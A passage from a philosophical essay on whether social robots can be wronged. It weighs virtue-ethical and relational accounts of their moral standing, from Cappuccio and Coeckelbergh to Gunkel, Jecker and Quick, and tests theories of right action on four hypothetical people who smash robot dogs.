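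The reply defends the idea of character, but it makes it harder to tell from people's behaviour whether robots have changed those people's characters. Cappuccio and colleagues concede that character can be fragmented, and they settle for dispositions that are "relatively stable and locally consistent". A man with such dispositions might be domineering with his robot and considerate to his colleagues, because the two situations are so different. That would be a flaw in his character, but a much smaller one than the general sense of entitlement they describe. They could answer that the situations become more alike as robots become more like human assistants. This is plausible, but it makes the argument weaker when applied to the simple robots people own now.

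### The worker and the child

Cappuccio and colleagues use two examples to show that moral consideration for robots doesn't always require gentleness. In the first, a worker dismantles obsolete social robots, or tests new ones by kicking them hard as they walk. As the job becomes routine, he gets used to seeing the robots as machines, although they behave like living things. Cappuccio and colleagues think nobody should judge him badly for this, because he has never had a social relationship with the robots and his job requires him not to develop one.

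By this reasoning, the engineers who kicked Spot did nothing wrong. But the worker kicks lifelike things every day and has stopped minding, which is exactly what the Kantian argument gives us reason to worry about. Cappuccio and colleagues warn that shutting down one's feelings can seriously damage empathy. They could reply that the worker had no relationship with the robots and so had no feelings to shut down. But if he had to get used to seeing them as machines, he presumably saw them as something more at first.

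The other example is a child whose parents can no longer afford to maintain her robot dog and ask her to say goodbye to it. Cappuccio and colleagues advise the parents to handle this carefully, perhaps by sparing her the most upsetting parts of the separation or holding a funeral to make it easier to accept. The child might even learn to cope with loss, as she would when a living pet died. This advice is sensible, but it would be just as sensible if she had lost a teddy bear, which has never seemed to recognise anybody. The example shows that parents should respect a child's attachments, whether or not recognition has anything to do with them.

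Combining the examples gives a stranger result. Right after the robot dog's funeral, the worker could take the dog apart without doing anything wrong, even though nothing had changed except the person dealing with it. Cappuccio and colleagues can accept this because they judge relationships rather than robots. But "moral patient" is then an odd name for the dog, since the term usually describes a being itself, not its relationship with whoever is dealing with it.

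They judge a more disturbing pair of cases in the same way. They consider someone who obsessively collects sex robots in order to rape and torture them almost certainly vicious, but they would judge someone differently for doing the same things in a supervised programme to overcome violent tendencies. They don't think any general rule could sort such cases in advance. They therefore prefer good examples to bans, and hope to influence designers, codes of conduct and the way films portray robots.

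Peeters and Haselager suggest a gentler kind of therapy, in which patients would practise compassion with a sex robot that has a "consent-module". They think that if robots can foster vices, they may be able to foster virtues too. Sparrow rejects that inference, and Peeters and Haselager agree that researchers need more data on how interacting with robots influences people.

### The paradox of the human-like tool

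Cappuccio and colleagues concede that their argument exposes a conflict in the idea of a social robot. Companies encourage people to become emotionally attached to a machine that behaves like a companion, but sell it as a product to use and throw away. They call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing robots paradox". They write that owning an intelligent, autonomous agent and using it as an instrument is "precisely the definition of slavery". They fear that owners will come to think like slaveholders, although they don't think today's robots are slaves in the sense of having a freedom that owners take away.

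Cappuccio and colleagues think the conflict is mainly emotional and causes harm through habits and biases that people don't notice. It need not involve a logical contradiction. A child can love a puppet during the show and put it in a box afterwards without holding inconsistent beliefs.

Cappuccio and colleagues suspect that robot servants could corrupt people more than human slaves did. In their view, a slaveholder should at least feel that his slaves call his conduct into question, whereas a robot's owner feels no responsibility because he knows nobody is there to do so. But there is little historical evidence that slaves' humanity restrained their masters much. The suggestion also conflicts with Cappuccio and colleagues' earlier claim that knowing a robot is a machine makes no moral difference. If that knowledge can remove an owner's sense of responsibility, it might also weaken the compassionate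 habits that their argument for considerate treatment relies on.

Cappuccio and colleagues consider two ways to resolve the paradox. Designers could make robots less human-like, as Flattery also recommends, but then the children, patients and older people the robots are meant to help might not trust them. Alternatively, users could learn to care for and respect their robots. Some would then become too attached to part with a robot when it stopped being useful, and attachment could make the conflict worse for anyone who still had to treat the robot as a tool. Kim and McGill's finding that people who humanise machines may dehumanise each other is another reason for caution.

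Cappuccio and colleagues suspect that any real solution would need a new concept of recognition, which they leave to future work. In *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory*, Cappuccio sketches what that concept might involve. He compares robots to works of art, which people value for more than their usefulness. Each robot would have its own needs and a personality that reflected its history with its human companions, and it could decline some of their requests. He also calls for a new concept of ownership to suit such a relationship.

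This proposal addresses the problem of unearned mastery, since someone whose robot can refuse an order is no longer an absolute master. A robot's face might also help. The 2021 editorial by Cappuccio and colleagues describes work by Chris Chesher and Fiona Andreallo, who argue that a robot's face and gaze can make people feel morally evaluated. But these changes would also make robots more human-like, and they would still be for sale. An owner who disliked being refused could have the robot reset or replace it with one that always obeyed.

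## Moral standing that comes from relations

The virtue arguments give people reasons to treat robots well, but those reasons all concern the people themselves. Coeckelbergh thinks this leaves a robot with at best a "weak" kind of standing, which it gets through the person who deals with it. He and Gunkel argue instead that philosophers have been wrong about where moral standing comes from, for animals and human beings as well as for robots.

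### Reversing the usual order

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, think that we meet a thing in some social situation, begin to treat it as someone or as something, and only afterwards "find" in it the features that seem to justify this. For example, a family that brings home a puppy names it and worries about its first night alone before anybody has asked whether dogs are conscious. Defenders of the feature-based view, by contrast, ask what a thing is before they ask how people ought to treat it.

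This is plausible as a description, and Nyholm, whom they quote, thinks Gunkel is probably right about it. But a reason people find later can still justify what they do. A juror who dislikes a defendant on sight may look for evidence against him, and that evidence may still prove his guilt. If the puppy turned out to be a robot, most families would change their minds about some of what they owed it, such as whether they could leave it switched off for two weeks.

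The relational authors therefore need a reason to doubt that moral standing depends on a being's features. Coeckelbergh (2013) gives two in *The Moral Standing of Machines*. First, nobody can observe another being's mind directly, so we can never be certain that it has the relevant feature. Second, even if we could be certain, we have no "Book of Values" in which to look up whether that feature confers standing. People have often been badly mistaken about moral standing, for example when they denied it to slaves and animals.

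The first doubt is weaker than it seems. We can't be certain that a dog feels pain, but we have far better grounds for thinking so than for thinking that a toaster does. Coeckelbergh himself says that philosophers picked up the demand for absolute certainty from Descartes and should drop it. Without it, the feature-based view needs only reasonable confidence about other minds, which people often have. The second doubt is harder to answer, but it applies to relations too, since no Book of Values says that relations confer standing.

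Coeckelbergh argues that the question of what we know about another being becomes "obsolete" once we stand in a relation to it. People who live with an animal or a robot already know it, in the unspoken way that people know how to ride a bicycle. Such knowledge is real, and philosophers who have never encountered a Paro could learn from talking to people who own one. But an owner might stroke her Paro every evening for ten years without learning whether it feels anything, because its designers built it to respond the same way whether or not it does.

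Another of his objections is stronger. He argues that the feature-based view can't explain the gap between what people believe about robots and how they treat them. Owners of Pleo and Paro know they have bought a machine, yet they take care not to drop it and talk to it as they would to a baby. If standing depends only on features, this behaviour is a mistake, and philosophers can only ask the owners whether they realise that the robot is a machine. They do, so ignorance can't explain how they behave. But play, or Sweeney's fictional overlay, could explain it without giving the robot any standing.

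### How standing grows

Coeckelbergh's *Towards a social-relational approach* (2010) starts from the idea that people know a robot only as it appears to them, not as it is in itself, and that their society shapes how it appears. In the 2013 paper, he considers a simpler relational view, on which a being's standing depends on its place in a web of natural and social relations, as some ecological and Marxist thinkers hold. He worries that relations would then become one more set of facts for experts to check, so he turns to the relation between the being and the people who ascribe standing to it.

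Religion, technology and above all language influence that relation before anyone asks about moral standing. It matters whether people call a robot "it" or "he", or a "machine" or a "companion". Coeckelbergh cites an experiment by Darling in which people watched small insect-like toys called Hexbugs and were then told to smash them. They hesitated significantly longer when the experimenters had introduced the toy with a name or a life story. This is good evidence that words change how people treat robots, but it shows that words change a robot's standing only if standing consists in how people treat it, which is disputed.

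Coeckelbergh compares moral standing to money. According to the philosopher John Searle, a banknote is money because people collectively declare that it is. This seems to conflict with the 2013 paper, which says that nobody can declare or decide moral standing and that it "has to grow". The two claims are compatible if a community can gradually change a thing's standing but no individual can. For example, a town might come to use bus tickets as money, though a shopkeeper couldn't make them money just by announcing it.

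Coeckelbergh avoids saying that a robot could be wronged. He makes no claim about the moral standing of robots and doubts, from his experience of current ones, that people will ever relate to them as full "others". When an elderly person has grown attached to a Paro, he thinks we should discuss the relationship instead of Paro's moral standing. Still, his view implies that a robot could be wronged in a society that had moved toward relating to robots as "others", though presumably not in one that still regards them as things.

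### The face of the robot

Gunkel's version comes from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. When I meet another person, their "face" calls on me to respond before I know anything about them. A passenger who sees a stranger stumble on a train puts out a hand without first considering whether the stranger is conscious. Levinas thought only human beings could make this kind of demand. Gunkel, following Jacques Derrida and others, wants the category of the "other" to include animals and perhaps machines.

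Coeckelbergh welcomes this but worries that philosophers will become absorbed in theories of the face. He borrows an example from Donna Haraway, who writes about encounters between people and animals. Haraway criticizes Derrida's account of standing naked in front of his cat and wondering how it sees him. She complains that he wrote about his own shame and the history of philosophy, although he surely knew how to greet the cat. Coeckelbergh wants similar stories about particular people and particular robots, and asks whether anyone will ever say of a friend that she has "met her robot".

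If a robot confronts someone as an other, then on Gunkel's view the obligation is to the robot, and a person who ignores that obligation presumably wrongs the robot itself. This comes closer to a direct duty than anything in Coeckelbergh. But Levinas's idea explains a first response better than what comes afterwards. The woman in Sparrow's example who drags a drowning "dog" out of the river is right not to stop and check what it is. Once she sees the wiring and realizes it is a robot, she has no reason to wrap it in a blanket. What she has learned about the thing changes what she ought to do, and Gunkel needs to explain why it should.

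Sætra (2021) argues in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* that the relational approach is indirectly feature-based, because a thing's features largely determine how people relate to it. A whimpering robot, for example, gets sympathy that a silent one doesn't. Abootaleb Safdari similarly thinks that Coeckelbergh risks returning to the feature-based approach he set out to avoid. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that they never meant to get rid of features. In their view, features count as they appear to people within a social setting, and nobody has access to features apart from how they appear.

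This answers Sætra only as far as causes are concerned, since the whimper may cause the sympathy without justifying it. But people usually care about a whimper because they take it as a sign of pain, and a person who finds out there was no pain will often say she was wrong about something. If features matter only as they appear, it's hard to say what she was wrong about. Coeckelbergh holds that some ways of seeing a robot are better than others, and that people can work out which in particular situations. But he doesn't give a test, and the most obvious one is whether a way of seeing the robot matches what the robot is like.

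### Jecker on valuable relationships

Nancy Jecker, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, is much more definite. Her *Can we wrong a robot?* (2023) asks whether some acts towards robots would be "wrong to the robot", and her answer is yes, according to the university's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*. She distinguishes three possible grounds for moral standing: a being's own features, people's responses to it, and the value of relationships with it. She develops the third, arguing that social robots may lack consciousness, but that people's relationships with them, if highly valuable, may be enough to justify treating the robots with respect. She still regards factory robots and vacuum cleaners as simple tools.

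Her main example is Samantha, a sex robot on display at an Austrian electronics festival in 2017. Visitors reportedly molested the robot, broke two of its fingers and left it badly damaged and heavily soiled. Burnaby Now's *Do sex dolls deserve respect?* quotes an observation from Jecker's paper that Western philosophy tends to regard robots as things nobody can wrong. It also reports that she doesn't think it's easy to dismiss the idea that Samantha was wronged. She grants that Samantha can't suffer or have preferences of its own. But she also cites critics writing about disability, who object that requiring moral self-government for moral standing would exclude people with severe intellectual impairments, people with dementia and most animals.

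The disability objection is a good objection to views that base moral standing on rational autonomy. But if standing depends on sentience, the objection doesn't support extending it to Samantha, because Samantha, unlike people with dementia, can't suffer.

Samantha is also an odd example for an argument about close relationships. The visitors had only just met the robot, and nothing suggests they valued it. If relationships give robots standing, Samantha's must come from somebody else's relationship with it, or from the kind of relationship people could have with such robots. The first option would make the damage look like an offence against the person who cared about the robot. The second would protect every sex robot, including those nobody has ever cared about.

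Jecker draws on traditions outside mainstream Western philosophy to make respect for robots seem less strange. In Shinto, a Japanese religious tradition, spirits called *kami* inhabit all things, including objects Westerners regard as inanimate. She also appeals to the Sherpa people's reverence for the Himalayas and to deep ecology, an environmental philosophy. She compares our attitude to a robot with how we might relate to a majestic mountain. Someone who approaches a robot with this attitude will probably treat it better.

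These comparisons support respect more than they support the claim that a robot can be wronged. If a spirit inhabits a robot, kicking the robot may well offend someone, but that depends on what is in the robot. People who don't believe in the spirit may have a reason to respect those who do, without owing the robot anything. Deep ecology also fits awkwardly with the relational view. As Sætra describes it, Arne Næss's version holds that even midges and ticks have value just by being what they are, whatever human beings think of them. A robot that matters because someone values their relationship with it has moral standing for nearly the opposite reason.

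A wedding ring shows the difficulty more simply. It may contribute to one of the most valuable relationships in a person's life, and a thief who melts it down does something seriously wrong, but nobody thinks he wrongs the ring. Jecker could reply that a social robot is a party to the relationship, whereas the ring only symbolizes one. People do experience the two differently, but the reply depends on the robot being able to take part in a relationship, and so far it can only act as if it does.

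### Quick on empathy

Oliver Quick tries to get from the experience of empathy to an obligation. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, distinguishes three things that researchers call empathy. Someone who sees a stranger crying may work out that he is sad, may come to share his sadness, or may simply see that he is sad, without any reasoning. Quick thinks the third kind underlies the other two and takes his account of it from early twentieth-century phenomenologists, philosophers who studied how things present themselves in experience. His argument has four premises:

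1. What people feel for a robot is as genuine as what they feel for a person, whatever the robot has inside.
2. The experience of something as an "experiencing Other" is of one kind, whatever that other really is.
3. When an action looks intentional, people perceive it as coming from an experiencing other.
4. People owe moral consideration to others whom they perceive as experiencing.

It follows that anyone who empathises with a robot owes it at least "minimal" moral consideration. To sympathise with the robot, a person must also feel for it, judge that its trouble is serious and not its own fault, and care about that trouble in some way. Quick thinks people sometimes sympathise with robots. He cites Bartneck and Hu's version of an obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a robot. They showed compassion for it but still went up to the maximum voltage.

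On this account, consideration is owed to the robot, so a person who withholds it seems to wrong the robot itself. But only people who experience the robot as an other owe it consideration. Quick follows Max Scheler, who held that brutality means disregarding an experience one has already perceived in someone else. A person who sees only a log of wood isn't being brutal to it. Quick thinks a person who honestly experiences a robot as an unfeeling object commits no moral failure by giving it no consideration.

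The first three premises are fairly plausible, but the step to the fourth is doubtful. A straight stick looks bent in water, and the experience of seeing a bent stick is genuine, but no one has to treat the stick as bent. Quick denies that empathy with a robot is a perceptual mistake, because the robot presents the same signs of experience as a person, and someone who ignores them misses part of the situation. But someone who knows how the robot works has more information than someone who only watches it, and the extra information is evidence against the appearance of experience.

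Quick's position is harder to defend for human beings. Some people look at members of another group and see nobody who matters. Quick rightly condemns this as dehumanisation, even though the people who do it aren't brutal in Scheler's sense. He says they reject what is there to experience. Yet a person who sees a robot as a mere object hasn't failed in any way. The natural explanation is that the human victims have experiences, whether or not anybody perceives them, and the robot doesn't. On that explanation, having experiences matters more to moral standing than the encounter does.

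### Habits, practices and the Kantian dog

In 2020, Coeckelbergh tried to combine the relational approach with virtue ethics. He thinks that virtue ethicists such as Sparrow focus too much on individuals and leave out how people acquire virtues and vices from others. He draws on Alasdair MacIntyre, who holds that people learn virtues within practices. MacIntyre defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity, such as medicine or chess, with its own standards of excellence and rewards that people can get only by taking part. A young doctor, for example, learns patience from older doctors and from an inherited medical tradition.

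If this is right, we should ask where the person who abuses a robot learned to do it. A child who kicks a robot in a mall may have learned to do so at home, at school or at a football club. Coeckelbergh connects the abuse of sex robots with prostitution and with marriages in which people tolerate rape. The vice then belongs partly to social practices, and criticising one man at a festival does not address most of it.

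Coeckelbergh extends the argument to the body, using the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of *habitus*. People absorb the order of their society as ways of standing, moving and feeling, mostly without intending to. A person brought up to defer to others, for example, may lower her voice in front of a superior without thinking. Coeckelbergh describes such habits as performances that society choreographs. Kicking a robot involves bodily habits as well as attitudes, and a person who wants to become less cruel may need to practise different gestures. He thinks individuals are still responsible for what they do, because they can change how they move, with help from those around them.

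This usefully corrects the picture of an abuser alone with his robot, and it could also explain why a company or a school should care about how people treat its machines. But the bodily part of the account doesn't distinguish cruelty from many other acts. An engineer who tests Spot's balance makes roughly the same movement as a bully who kicks it, and a boxer spends years learning to hit people within a practice that has demanding standards of excellence. The purpose of the movement distinguishes these cases from cruelty, which brings us back to Sparrow's question about what the person enjoys and wants.

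The account also depends on facts about habits. Coeckelbergh says he makes no prediction about how robot abusers will later treat people, so he avoids the usual form of the carry-over claim. But he still holds that people acquire vices through repeated performance. Researchers could test whether kicking robots has this effect, but nobody has done so over a long period.

In the same year Coeckelbergh set out four conditions under which a robot has moral standing "indirectly", through the human beings who deal with it. He calls such a robot a "Kantian dog", after Kant's argument about the man who shoots his dog. Each condition is enough by itself:

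- Other people would see someone who mistreated the robot as a bad person.
- Someone has become attached to the robot or feels empathy for it.
- The robot takes part in play or work that is worth continuing.
- Someone seriously doubts whether the robot has moral standing of its own.

These conditions are much easier to apply than the earlier relational theory. For example, a nurse shouldn't hit a patient's companion robot, because the patient cares about it. Coeckelbergh thinks a robot has more standing the more fully it meets the conditions. An ordinary teddy bear can meet some of them, but an interactive "Teddy Bear 2.0" would meet them more fully. The conditions don't settle whether anybody wrongs the robot itself. Coeckelbergh leaves that question open, though he can't see how robots could have direct standing. We owe the duties on his list to human beings, with one possible exception.

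The fourth condition is the exception. Suppose I am careful with an octopus because I am not sure whether it can suffer. I would lose that reason if I learned that octopuses feel nothing. Coeckelbergh counts the reason as indirect because the doubt is mine, but it concerns the octopus, so the argument from doubt is better understood as a cautious version of the feature-based view. It gives little protection to today's robots, since few people seriously doubt that they feel nothing, but it might matter a good deal for later ones.

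The first condition has a different weakness. In a town where people gathered to cheer the beating of robots, nobody would think worse of a man who beat one. If the robots' standing depends on his reputation, they have none on this ground. Coeckelbergh could say that the town's whole practice is vicious, as his use of MacIntyre allows, but he would then need a standard of virtue that doesn't come from the town.

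### Beings nobody relates to

If standing comes from relations, then a being with no relations seems to have no standing. A hermit whom everybody has forgotten would lose their moral standing, and a fish in an unexplored part of the ocean would never have had any. A Paro robot on someone's lap would have standing, while an identical one in a warehouse wouldn't. Most people can accept this result for Paro, but not for the hermit. Sætra likewise argues that the relational approach has potentially absurd consequences in marginal cases.

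Liu and Wang (2026), in *Research on the moral status of social robots based on relational continuity*, make this difficulty worse. They find shortcomings in the feature-based, relational and behavioural approaches, and propose to judge a robot's status by how irreplaceable it is in a network of social relations. They measure this by how deeply the robot is embedded in interactions, how much people depend on what it does, and how strong their emotional connection with it is. For robots, this standard is more usable than Gunkel's or Coeckelbergh's, and it fits the owners who held funerals for their AIBOs. But it might give a robot that someone depends on for their medication a higher status than one that nobody needs, even if the two were otherwise the same. Extending the standard to people would be disastrous, since the lonely are often the easiest to replace in this sense and need protection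 the most.

Relational ethicists can reply that relations go far beyond friendship. Coeckelbergh points out that people are already involved with animals they will never meet, for example through what they eat. For Levinas, a stranger also makes a demand on people who have no prior tie to them. For beings still further away, Coeckelbergh appeals to moral imagination, an idea he takes from work on the American philosopher John Dewey. If we can imagine having a relationship with a being or feeling empathy for it, that may be enough.

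This reply restores moral standing to the hermit and the fish, but it also gives standing to too many other things. A child can imagine a relationship with a stapler. Coeckelbergh could exclude the stapler by asking which relationships people can *sensibly* imagine, but that depends on what the being could contribute or suffer. He also gives a better reply, that indirect standing adds to any direct standing a being may have. The fish then keeps whatever protection its capacity for pain gives it, but relations only supplement the feature-based view and no longer replace it.

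### Standing that varies between cultures

Relations with robots differ from place to place. Jecker claims that people in Japan value robots for their own sake, while Japanese manufacturers market the same machines to Western countries as useful. Jecker, Atiure and Ajei (2022), in *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, develop an African relational view from ubuntu philosophy, which Wareham also uses. Generalisations about cultures need care, since the children who kicked Robovie 2 did so in a shopping complex in Osaka, where Shinto is familiar. But if cultures relate to robots differently, a relational account seems to imply that shipping a robot abroad can change its moral standing.

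Müller, Kęstutis Mosakas and Anna Puzio have all worried that this leads to relativism. But in *Not Relational Enough?* (2024), Puzio argues for an "eco-relational" approach rather than a return to features, and asks whether robot ethics has explored relationships with non-human beings deeply enough.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that a society without fixed standards can still have standards. They quote the communication scholar Robert Scott, for whom relativism means that people have to establish standards together and keep renewing them. They also cite Charles Ess's ethical pluralism, in which cultures share norms but interpret and apply them differently. For example, two societies may both believe in honouring the dead, although one buries them and the other burns them. Once a community has settled a thing's moral standing, that standing becomes a social fact that, like money, individuals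 can't change at will.

That answer seems adequate for robots. If one country gives old robots funerals and another recycles them, the robots have nothing at stake, and a visitor can respect local custom as they would with a flag or a shrine. The answer is far less adequate for beings who do have something at stake. A banknote really does lose its value when a government withdraws it, and people who then treat it as worthless are not mistaken. But a society that stops treating some group as human is making a terrible mistake, because the group's members keep their moral standing even though they lose protection.

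Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that their approach allows people to criticise exclusion, and that feature-based criteria have often served to justify it. People have indeed used rationality as an excuse for treating others as less than human. But in many of these cases, critics could answer that the victims *were* rational and could suffer, which is an appeal to features. A purely relational critic of slavery would have had more difficulty, because slaveholders and slaves already stood in close, long-established relations.

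Coeckelbergh's best example suggests that relations help people discover moral standing but don't create it. He imagines someone whom propaganda has persuaded that a certain group of people don't count. Argument has failed to change this person's mind, but when they meet a member of the group, they begin to doubt what they have learned. The most natural description is that the encounter let them see what had been true all along. If so, a relation with a robot might mislead people about its moral standing just as easily as it might help them discover it.

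### Attachment by design

The design of a social robot influences whether people come to love it. Burnaby Now quotes Jecker as saying that users are apt to bond with a robot that has a name, a backstory, an adorable face and a sweet voice, and that they respond quite differently to one with a plainer, functional design. If these bonds give robots moral standing, manufacturers can create that standing through design, and a company with better animators will give its robots more of it.

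*Dangerous liaisons* (2025) turns this into a general objection to the relational approach. People often make mistakes in how they relate morally to others, and social AI increases the risk because its makers design it to evoke moral responses. It displays traits and forms of interaction that people would rightly take seriously in a human or an animal. Since we can't take these interactions at face value, we need further grounds to tell in which relations people are right to ascribe moral standing.

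Quick would answer that a feeling is no less genuine because someone intended to produce it. People bred dogs partly for their appeal, and nobody concludes that love of dogs is fake. But a dog's appealing whimper usually accompanies something the dog feels, whereas a robot's maker has supplied only the appeal. Breeding changed how strongly people respond to dogs, but it did not create the reason to treat them well.

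Jecker argues that because design decisions shape people's attachments, society should ask which kinds of relationship with robots it wants before it builds them. That is sensible advice, and if society wants fewer such attachments, it leads to much the same conclusion as Flattery's principle. But it doesn't show that the attachments give robots standing, because someone has to judge which relationships are worth having, and that judgement can't depend on how attached people already are.

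Liu and Wang's standard might help, because lasting ties are harder to fake than a moment's pity, and a long relationship gives a person time to find out what a robot is like and whether it does them good. But companies that sell companion robots have good reason to make them hard to give up. A successful product would maximise daily interaction, dependence and emotional connection, so a robot that made its owner isolated and needy might score highest. To avoid this, Liu and Wang would need to add a measure of whether the relationship is good for the person. The robot's status would then depend mainly on human welfare, as in Coeckelbergh's account of the Kantian dog.

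### What happens to human beings

Some philosophers apply the relational approach to people as well, holding that human standing comes from the interactions and practices through which people learn to respect each other. *Dangerous liaisons* points out that social AI then threatens our understanding of human standing as well as our judgement about machines, because if machines can imitate those interactions, it becomes unclear what the interactions establish in anyone's case. A feature-based theorist has a similar problem with machines that imitate human traits, but can at least say that imitating suffering is different from suffering.

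Gunkel and Coeckelbergh see the extension to humans as an advantage. They describe their approach as a mirror that makes people examine how they relate to each other as well as to machines, and they want to end the assumption that humans stand at the top of a moral hierarchy. Sætra doubts that they succeed, because if robots matter because of how humans relate to them, human responses still determine moral standing. He calls this "neo-anthropocentrism". His criticism seems right, but it weakens their claim to have left human-centred ethics behind more than it weakens relational standing itself, since Kant's argument about the dog is openly human-centred and is no worse for that.

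A nursing home manager who has come to think of robots as valued companions may find it easier not to hire another nurse. Jecker mentions understaffed homes that use robots to lead exercises, read stories and offer some emotional closeness, though she isn't suggesting that people give up human relationships or treat them as less important. No one has shown that respect for robots reduces hiring, but Kim and McGill's research on people who humanise machines gives some reason to look for such an effect. Coeckelbergh himself writes that some questions, such as the treatment of animals, are more urgent than the standing of robots. But refraining from kicking a robot takes nothing away from anyone, and Sætra rejects the idea that research must always go to whatever critics consider most important.

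The conflict becomes serious only when someone has to choose, as when a widow can save from a fire either the robot she has lived with for ten years or a neighbour she has never met. The robot would score much higher for her on Liu and Wang's three dimensions. Almost everyone thinks she must save the neighbour, and Coeckelbergh agrees that people come first. He assumes that direct standing is stronger than indirect standing, and he personally believes that people have direct standing because they are human. He suggests treating this as a working assumption instead of an absolute truth. Even so, the neighbour's claim to rescue doesn't depend on her relations with the widow or with anyone else.

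## Whether the wrong depends on the abuser's character

Virtue arguments seem to give robots less secure protection than people have, because they base the reason not to hurt a robot on the character of the person who might hurt it, and character varies. A neighbour in a burning house, by contrast, has the same claim on a cruel rescuer as on a kind one. If abusing a robot is wrong because it damages the abuser's character, it should not be wrong for someone whose character it leaves unchanged. Likewise, if it is wrong because it reveals a bad character, it should not be wrong for someone who can do it without having one.

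Some duties do depend on a person's character. A recovering alcoholic, for example, may have a duty to stay out of bars even if his friends don't. But a man who punches a stranger wrongs the stranger whether or not the punch makes the man more callous. People who object to robot abuse usually think of it as more like the punch, whereas the virtue arguments may show only that it is wrong for people whose character it would harm.

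### Four people with hammers

Suppose four people each buy a cheap robot dog every month for a year and smash it with a hammer while it cowers and whimpers. The robots are identical and feel nothing, and nobody else sees or minds.

Martin enjoys the whimpering, and over the year he becomes rougher with his children. Vera enjoys it just as much, but she stays as gentle with people as she was before. Owen feels nothing and is passing the time. Tess has a history of violence, and she smashes her robots in a supervised programme meant to help her stop attacking people, like the one Cappuccio and colleagues imagine.

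The carry-over argument, which Flattery took from Kant, implies that Martin acts wrongly but seems to give Vera no reason to stop. A defender could answer that in January she couldn't have known she would turn out to be harmless, just as a driver who takes a blind corner at speed has driven badly even if he meets nobody. That is a fair reply for the first year, but the risk shrinks as evidence comes in, and after twenty harmless years Vera would have very little reason left to stop. A defender could also propose one rule for everyone, since nobody can tell the Martins from the Veras in advance. This may be sensible, but Vera would then have to stop because of what Martin does.

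Owen has no sympathy to override, so smashing robots can't wear it down. If he feels nothing because years of smashing have numbed him, the argument can count against those earlier years, but it gives him little reason to stop now. That reason gets weaker the more sympathy a person has lost. The argument supports Tess's therapy if the therapy makes her less violent.

### Slote's standard and Hursthouse's

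*Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action* (Kawall, 2014) compares two well-known virtue-ethical accounts of right action that don't depend on carry-over. Michael Slote defends agent-based virtue ethics, on which whether an act is right or wrong depends on the motives of the person who does it. He counts an act as morally acceptable if it comes from a good motive, such as caring about others, or at least doesn't come from a bad one, such as malice or "indifference to humanity". Rosalind Hursthouse defends qualified-agent virtue ethics, on which an act is right if and only if a virtuous person would characteristically do it in the circumstances. The word "characteristically" excludes what such a person might do when drugged or exhausted. Hursthouse also makes an exception for tragic dilemmas. A parent who can save only one of her children may decide rightly,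 although what she does is too terrible to call right.

Vera's case is easy for Slote's theory. She acts from cruelty, just as Martin does, so her act is wrong however she treats people afterwards. On Coeckelbergh's reading, Sparrow would condemn her for the same reason.

But Owen's case is a problem for the theory, because it makes the wrongness of smashing the robot depend on his attitude to other people. Indifference to a machine isn't indifference to humanity, so his smashing it seems acceptable. However, Slote adds that a person's overall motivation depends on their general disposition as well as on what moves them at the time. If Owen would also step over an injured cyclist, the same act may be wrong.

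Tess has mixed motives, since she wants to stop being violent but may also enjoy the hammering. Kawall discusses a similar case, in which a philanthropist funds a hospital partly out of concern for others and partly out of vanity, either of which would have been enough on its own. It is unclear what Slote's theory implies about such cases. Daniel Doviak proposes that an act is right if it expresses the greatest available balance of virtue over vice. On this view the philanthropist's act would probably be right, and so would Tess's if she had no better treatment. But Kawall points out that the proposal seems to make it wrong to give someone a glass of water if one could have cared a little more whether they enjoyed it. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* also finds Doviak's attempt to reconcile agent-based ethics with common sense inadequate.

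Kawall's more basic complaint is that Slote conflates assessing an act with assessing its motive. He takes from Doviak the case of a malicious man who refrains from hurting an innocent person only because he fears getting caught. The man's motive is poor, so on Slote's account even his restraint is unacceptable. Similarly, if Vera left her robot alone one month only because the neighbours might hear the hammer, she would apparently still do wrong. It is more natural to say that she did nothing wrong that month but deserves no credit for it.

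Hursthouse can say this because she asks what a virtuous person would do when faced with the robot, and the answer is the same whoever has the hammer. If a virtuous person would spare the robot, then Martin, Vera and Owen all act wrongly, and Owen can't excuse himself by saying he felt nothing.

A theory called "agent-based" doesn't always judge an act by the character of the person who does it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on virtue ethics classes Linda Zagzebski with Slote as an agent-based theorist, but she defines a wrong act as one that a practically wise person characteristically would not do and would feel guilty about doing. Her standard is an ideal person rather than the actual abuser, so it has the same advantage as Hursthouse's. Cappuccio and colleagues cite Zagzebski and call their own view agent-based and exemplarist, so they too could hold Owen to a standard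 that doesn't depend on his own character. However, they also say that mistreating robots is bad because it stops the user from improving himself, a reason that does vary from one user to another.

Tess's case is harder for Hursthouse to handle than Owen's. Robert Johnson objects that a habitual liar ought to keep a log of her lies, although no honest person would need to. Similarly, a virtuous person has no violent tendencies to treat, so would never join Tess's programme. Valerie Tiberius answers that an act is right if it accords with the reasons that would guide a completely virtuous person, and that wanting to improve oneself is one of those reasons. Kawall instead replaces the virtuous person who acts with one who observes, so that an act is permissible if at least one virtuous observer, fully informed and thinking clearly, would deem it so. Such an observer could approve of Tess's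 therapy if it worked and nothing gentler did.

This repair raises a problem, because an observer who takes account of Tess's history can presumably also take account of Vera's twenty harmless years. Whether those years would make any difference depends on why the observer objects to smashing robots.

The table gives the verdict that each theory supports, leaving out any objection based on other people's feelings or property.

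| Person | Carry-over argument | Agent-based virtue ethics | Qualified-agent virtue ethics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin, whose cruelty spreads to people | Wrong, because he becomes crueller to people | Wrong, because he acts from cruelty | Wrong, if a virtuous person would spare the robot |
| Vera, whose cruelty never spreads | Not wrong, once it is clear that she is harmless | Wrong, because she acts from cruelty | Wrong, if a virtuous person would spare the robot |
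| Owen, who feels nothing | Not wrong | Acceptable, unless he is also indifferent to people | Wrong, if a virtuous person would spare the robot |
| Tess, who is in supervised therapy | Not wrong, if the therapy works | Unclear, because her motives are mixed | Not right on Hursthouse's wording, but a virtuous observer could permit it |

### Why a virtuous person would spare a robot

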